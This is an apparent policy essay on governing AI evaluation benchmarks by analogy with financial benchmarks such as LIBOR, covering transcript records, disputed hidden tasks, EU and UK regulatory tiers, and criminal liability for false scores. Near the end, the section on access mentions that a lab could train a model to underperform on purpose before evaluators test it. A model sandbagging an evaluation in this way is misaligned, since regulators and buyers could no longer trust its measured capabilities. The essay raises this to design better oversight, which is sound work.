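The transcripts are the most important records to keep. An auditor can recalculate LIBOR from the banks' old quotes, but an AI model may not give the same answers twice, and the lab may have withdrawn it by the time of the audit. With the transcripts, the auditor can grade the original answers again. If the grader marked 5% of them wrongly, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. A run of 500 tasks with 200,000 characters of plain text each takes only about 100 megabytes to store.

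Because the transcripts contain hidden questions, the administrator has to control who reads them. It could let a few members of the audit team read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for labs' secrets. IOSCO considers it the highest standard of transparency to publish enough sample data for users to reproduce a rate, and an AI administrator could do this for the public with tasks it has retired.

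### A lab says a task is broken

Suppose a lab's model scores 64% on a hidden benchmark of 500 coding tasks. The administrator gives the lab the result for each numbered task, but not the tasks themselves. The lab complains that task 217 must be broken, because its model failed all five attempts but reliably solves public tasks of the same type.

The lab can't prove this without seeing the task, so the administrator shouldn't demand proof. Under Principle 16, somebody who did not write or approve task 217 would handle the complaint. That person could mix task 217 with nine others chosen at random and send all ten to two outside programmers who have promised confidentiality. The programmers would not know which task was in dispute, who had complained or which models had passed. They would decide whether each task's description contains everything a competent programmer needs to pass its tests.

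If the programmers find a fault in task 217, the administrator can tell the lab that the tests required a detail missing from the description. It can add that it will remove the task for every model, which will raise the lab's score from 64.0% to 64.1%. If the programmers find no fault, the administrator can report that two independent reviewers considered the task fair. Neither answer reveals what the task is about. But a lab that complained about 200 tasks would learn from such answers which of its failures were genuine and worth training on. The administrator could instead give that lab a total, such as "we upheld 30 of your 200 complaints", and let it appeal to the oversight body.

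Even correct decisions can favour the lab that complains most. Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks are broken. Models A and B each solve 300 of the sound tasks and happen to pass 20 of the broken ones, but not the same 20. Lab A has a team that investigates every failure and reports the 30 broken tasks its model failed, while Lab B reports nothing.

| | All 500 tasks | Without the 30 that Lab A reported | Without all 50 broken tasks |
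|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64.0% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Model B | 64.0% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

Every removal was justified, yet Lab A gained a four-point lead over an equally good model. To prevent this, the administrator should search the whole benchmark for faults when a complaint is upheld. The nine random tasks may give an early warning, since with this many faults there is a 61% chance that at least one of the nine is also broken. Until the search is finished, the administrator could leave the main score unchanged and publish a second score, labelled as incomplete, that excludes the tasks known to be faulty.

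Searching every task for flaws by hand takes a lot of work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that checks tasks one at a time for missing information, hidden technical requirements and weak grading. An administrator could use it to decide which tasks people should review first. For a hidden benchmark, the administrator would have to run the agent on its own computers with an open-weight model, so that no lab received the questions.

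Buyers and researchers should be able to complain as well, because a lab has no reason to report a test that wrongly accepts its model's work.

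## Which benchmarks should be bound by rules, and who should enforce them

An administrator can ignore complaints unless someone has the power to make it respond. IOSCO lacks that power over financial benchmarks because its principles are only recommendations. Governments created that power by writing much of the principles into law, and have since decided that the law covered too many benchmarks.

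### From recommendation to law

Britain legislated before IOSCO had finished writing its recommendations. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to manipulate a benchmark and put LIBOR under the FCA's supervision, according to KPMG's *Future of UK benchmarks regulation* (2026). The European Union's later Benchmarks Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), covered much more. It made IOSCO's recommendations on conflicts of interest, oversight, methodology, records and complaints mandatory. At first these duties applied to every administrator in the EU, however little money depended on its benchmarks.

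Some of the duties are stricter than IOSCO's. If an administrator can't adequately manage a conflict of interest, the regulator can order it to end the relationship that causes the conflict or to stop providing the benchmark. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could make Arena choose between selling to labs and ranking them.

AI scores fall outside the regulation. An index counts as a benchmark only if a financial instrument, a credit agreement or an investment fund uses it. A government contract that pays a lab a bonus for a high coding score is none of these.

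### The EU's tiers

Since January 2026, most of the duties have depended on how widely people use a benchmark and how much harm its failure would do.

| Tier | How a benchmark gets there |
|---|---|
| Critical | Contracts and funds worth at least €500 billion use it |
| | Or at least €400 billion, if it also has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm |
| | Or most of its submitters are in one country, where its failure would do serious harm |
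| Significant | Contracts and funds worth at least €50 billion on average use it over six months |
| | Or a regulator designates it because it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm |
| | Or its administrator asks to join, and at least €20 billion depends on it |
| Climate labels | Its administrator markets it under one of two official EU climate labels |
| Everything else | Most duties no longer apply |

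An outside auditor must check the administrator of a critical benchmark every year. If any user asks, the administrator must publish the details of the audit, a requirement IOSCO never recommended. The administrator must also license the benchmark on fair terms, since users have no alternative.

The regulator's most unusual power is to make banks submit figures to a critical benchmark. A bank that wants to stop has to give written notice, and the administrator has 14 days to tell the regulator how the bank's departure would affect the benchmark. The regulator can keep the bank on the panel for up to four weeks while it makes its own assessment. If it decides the benchmark might stop representing the market, it can order banks, including ones that have never been on the panel, to submit figures for up to a year. It can renew the order for up to five years in total. A 2019 amendment set that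 limit, which is about how long most LIBOR banks had thought it would take to move the world's contracts to other rates.

The regulator can make banks keep submitting quotes, but it can't order them to resume the lending that the quotes are supposed to measure. A regulator that forced labs to hand over their models for testing would have a similar problem, because access wouldn't make a bad test valid.

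### Why the EU and Britain are cutting back

The change in January 2026 came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025). According to its preamble, the original rules had put "a disproportionate regulatory burden" on administrators of smaller benchmarks. Administrators now have to track the total value of the financial products that use their benchmark, across all its currencies and periods, and notify the regulator when it reaches €50 billion. They then have 60 working days to apply for approval. If they don't get it, users have to replace the benchmark in their financial products, according to the law firm Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). Denmark's main interbank rate, CIBOR, passed the €50 billion threshold and so stayed under supervision, as FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* reported.

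The UK government's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025) goes further. It proposes to repeal Britain's version of the EU law and regulate only benchmarks and administrators that the Treasury designates on the FCA's advice. Up to 80% to 90% of Britain's administrators, of which there are about 45, would no longer be regulated, so as few as five to nine might remain. There would be no thresholds in pounds or euros, partly because administrators had complained that they struggle to calculate how much their benchmarks are used. The FCA would keep its power to make banks contribute to benchmarks. In July 2026 the Treasury was still considering responses to the proposal, according to KPMG.

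Neither government published an estimate of what the rules had cost small administrators, but a figure from the earlier FCA study suggests why size matters. The cheapest oversight committee in that study cost £117,000, which is 12% of a year's income for an administrator that earns £1 million and 0.1% for one that earns £100 million. Politics also played a role, since the British plan is part of a strategy to make the financial sector more competitive. It is too early to tell whether manipulation will increase among the benchmarks that the rules no longer cover.

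Both governments reserved their strongest powers for the most important benchmarks, and the Treasury credits those powers with the orderly end of LIBOR. This suggests that binding rules for AI evaluation suites should start with a short list of the most important ones.

The EU and Britain disagree about whether benchmark administrators should be able to volunteer for regulation. The EU lets an administrator opt in if its benchmarks have at least €20 billion of use, but the administrator must then wait four years before asking to leave. Some British administrators wanted the same option to reassure their clients. The Treasury refused because it wants to regulate only benchmarks whose failure could damage the whole market, and it warned against assuming that unregulated benchmarks are worse. AI evaluators would probably also like government approval to use in their marketing. Britain's approach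 seems better for AI, because supervising volunteers would leave a regulator less time for the tests on which safety depends.

### When a false figure is a crime

Since April 2013, British law has had two offences under the heading *Misleading statements etc in relation to benchmarks*. The first is giving false or misleading information for use in setting a benchmark, as a bank might with a quote. The second is creating a false impression of a price or interest rate, knowing that it may affect a benchmark, as a dealer might with a misleading trade. Both require the person to know that the statement or impression is false or misleading, or to be reckless about it. Motive is irrelevant, according to the official notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012), so a bank manager who lowers a quote to protect the bank's reputation is as guilty as a trader who does it for profit.

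Market abuse law applies more widely, covering people who ought to have known that their figures were false and any other behaviour that manipulates a benchmark's calculation. The FCA can fine people for market abuse without a criminal trial.

These offences were created too late to apply to the best-known LIBOR defendant, the trader Tom Hayes, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to defraud, an older and more general crime. A jury convicted him in August 2015, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. He served five and a half years, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. Carlo Palombo received four years in 2019 for conspiring to manipulate Euribor.

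The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025 on narrow grounds, set out in its summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). A LIBOR quote was an opinion about what a bank would pay to borrow, and on a given day a range of figures could be fair. Hayes admitted asking for figures within that range that would help his trades, but denied asking anyone to submit a figure they did not believe. The judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a quote influenced by a trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether the quotes reflected the submitters' real opinions. The judge in Palombo's case had made the same basic mistake, along with others.

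The court overturned the convictions because the trials were unfair. It did not declare that Hayes was innocent or that traders may influence quotes, and it said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

The case matters for AI because labs also choose within a range. Suppose a lab runs its model five times, gets 76%, 77%, 78%, 79% and 80%, and announces 80%. The model did score 80%, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove the statement false. But if the benchmark's rules require the average of all registered runs, the correct figure is 78%, and a lab that submits 80% as the average has made a false statement. A criminal offence would therefore be of little use until administrators had specified exactly what a lab must report. Even then, it would suit only invented scores and deliberate concealment. For careless mistakes, a public correction or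 a temporary ban would be enough, and would be less likely to deter researchers from publishing results.

### What AI law already asks of tests

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving AI benchmarks legal force. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security, and it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Branford and Kraft read the article more strictly than it is written, as requiring suppliers to benchmark these qualities so that the results help determine whether a product may be sold.

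For general-purpose models, the Act presumes a systemic risk if a lab used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. The lab can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly based on benchmark results. In both cases, a low score would help the lab. Labs that sign the Act's 2025 code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act.

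The United States currently relies more on promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

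In December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, in an accord that a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives later dates, in January, for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gave January 31, 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle what the auditors should check. Because the auditors will examine companies, they may never check whether the benchmarks behind a safety claim are any good.

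American policy can also change quickly. An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required AI companies to tell the government how their models did on safety tests. Trump revoked the order as soon as he returned to office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted.

A law would last longer. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws. Leaving out a licence makes it easier for new evaluators to start, but a judge would then have to decide from scratch whether each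 test was sound, probably in a hurry and with the lab's experts disputing it.

### Which AI benchmarks would be critical

The EU's thresholds measure the value of contracts that use a benchmark, which can be far more than the money at risk. On €50 billion of loans, an error of one basis point changes annual interest payments by €5 million. If ten government contracts each paid a £500,000 bonus for the same coding score, a similar amount could depend on a single task, though the contracts together might be worth only £50 million a year. Thresholds of this kind also don't cover safety decisions, which have no contract value.

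A better approach for AI would be to ask what happens because of a score. A benchmark could count as critical if its result does at least one of the following:

- triggers a legal duty or permission
- decides whether a lab may release a dangerous model or remove a safeguard
- determines more than, say, £50 million of payments a year

As in the financial rules, a benchmark should also be bound only if it has no practical substitute and a wrong result would be likely to do serious harm. Without those conditions, the list would soon include every test that a cautious lab mentions in its safety policy.

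| | University chemistry test | Arena's main ranking | Government test for weapons skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a legal duty | No | No | Possibly |
| Decides a safety question | Only if a lab adopts it | No | Yes |
| Determines large payments | No | Not directly | No |
| Practical substitutes | Many | Several | Few, because the tasks draw on secret knowledge |
| Suitable rules | Version numbers and a log of changes | Disclosure of conflicts and of versions tested | The full set, with a separate overseer |

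The university test shows why the duties shouldn't always fall on the administrator. Three chemists might publish 300 questions for a research paper, and two years later an AI lab might write in its safety policy that any model scoring above 60% needs extra security. The chemists had no part in this and may not know about it. EU law exempts an index provider who could not reasonably have known that people were using its index as a benchmark. An AI law should include the same exemption and make the lab responsible for having the test audited and naming a fallback. If the chemists had to pay for this, they would probably withdraw the questions.

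Arena has far more influence than the chemists, but buyers who distrust its ranking can consult other rankings or run their own trials. It belongs in a middle tier, where its main duty would be to disclose who pays it and how many versions each lab tried. If a regulator began using Arena's new alignment ranking to clear models for release, that ranking would become critical, and its administrator would also need independent oversight and outside audits.

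The government test matters most, but the financial rules would not cover it, because the EU exempts public authorities that produce benchmarks for public policy. That exemption may be reasonable for an inflation index, since outside economists can study its published method and compare it with shop prices. Outsiders cannot check a secret test of whether a model could help build a weapon. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had just reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

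A national audit office, or a parliamentary committee with security-cleared specialists, could check such a test without publishing the tasks. It could report whether the tasks cover the intended danger, whether the institute changed any of them after seeing results, and whether ministers or labs had asked it to.

### Entry, access and capture

Rules for critical benchmarks would still raise costs. A new evaluator with a better test might have to pay for audits and lawyers before it had a customer, while an established one could spread the expense over many customers. The EU's experience is good reason to take this seriously. Most of the problem goes away if the duties begin only when someone starts relying on the test for a critical purpose, with a grace period like the 60 working days for financial administrators.

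Labs might respond by refusing access. Arena and similar companies can test any model that is sold publicly, but a dangerous-capability test is most useful before release, when the lab controls who can use the model. A law could make access a condition of selling the model. Labs also use some models only internally, so a regulator would need a separate power to access those. A lab could still train a model to underperform before handing it over, just as an unwilling bank could submit a careless quote. Compulsory access therefore needs to include the lab's records of training and earlier tests.

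The largest labs may also come to control the rules. They have the staff to sit on every committee, they can afford costs that would stop a smaller rival, and regulators need their expertise. The EU has a modest safeguard that would work well for AI too. When a national regulator wants to designate a benchmark below the €50 billion threshold, it must ask ESMA, the European markets authority, for advice and publish its reasons. If it rejects that advice, it must publicly explain why. An AI regulator could publish its reasons too, along with a list of its meetings with labs.

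### People who have no seat

Branford and Kraft object on more basic grounds that better expert governance would leave the wrong people in charge. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who studied how ordinary, well-meant behaviour can add up to injustice. They argue that a few wealthy labs and elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and that everyone else has to compete on those benchmarks or work unnoticed, for example on languages that the popular tests ignore. They call this injustice avoidable because the large labs could change it and mostly don't.

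They have evidence that the experts have not done especially well. In a review they cite of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or none. Slightly less than half came with no evidence or argument that they measured what they were meant to measure. A separate analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks found that several asked disproportionately about men and Western places.

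The objection exposes a gap in IOSCO's approach, which counts as stakeholders only people who buy the benchmark or hold contracts that refer to it. Someone whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job has no such contract, and probably never learns which benchmark the employer relied on when buying the system. A committee of labs, buyers and academics would include nobody to represent that person.

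Branford and Kraft want regulators to require "true democratic oversight", with repeated tests for each local use and places where people can dispute the results. They criticize public voting sites such as Arena because visitors can pick an answer but can't argue about what a good answer is, and because labs gain from the visitors' unpaid work.

The paper's proposal suits systems that make decisions about people, because job applicants and disabled users may notice harms that an engineer would never think to test. It is harder to apply to tests of weapons skills, where debating the tasks openly would be dangerous. In those cases, the public can still debate how much risk is acceptable and who should decide, and leave the tasks to specialists. Local tests also make results somewhat harder to compare, which is a problem for a buyer choosing between ten models. The paper doesn't explain how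 to choose the participants or what happens when they disagree.

Regulation could make matters worse from this point of view, because an official list of critical benchmarks would give the tests on it more authority. A regulator could reduce that danger by stating what each test doesn't measure and giving affected people the right to ask for a test to be added or removed.

### Codes, contracts and statutes

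A voluntary code is the quickest way to start. MLCommons already holds companies that advertise an AILuminate grade to its rules, and can take away their right to use its trademark. An administrator can also revise its code as quickly as it revises its benchmark. But labs that dislike a code can avoid the benchmark, and an administrator that depends on their fees is reluctant to punish them.

Purchasing rules have more force, because a company that breaks them loses a sale. Without any new law, a government department could announce that it will consider a score only if an outsider ran the model, the lab registered every version it tried, and the administrator has disclosed its income from labs. EU regulators can publish a warning against a significant benchmark whose administrator breaks the rules, after which banks and funds cannot adopt it in new products. A government could send its own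 departments a similar warning about an AI benchmark. But purchasing rules affect only companies that want the government's business, and they don't cover a model that a lab keeps for itself.

Only a statute can compel access, punish a lab for lying to an evaluator, or keep a critical test running after its owner wants to stop, but statutes are slow to change. The EU's advisory committee gave its opinion on narrowing the Benchmarks Regulation in February 2024, and the change took effect almost two years later. A law that named particular AI benchmarks would be out of date before it applied. Britain's plan for financial benchmarks offers a way to avoid this problem. Parliament would set the criteria, the Treasury would keep the list of benchmarks, and the FCA would write the detailed duties.

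The regulator that supervises AI benchmarks should not run any of them, because it would then be supervising itself. That rules out Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models and belong to departments with an interest in the AI industry's success. A financial regulator would know how to investigate a suspicious number but would have to hire people who understand AI. A small new body could also work if its budget didn't come from the labs and it had the power to demand records from public and private evaluators.
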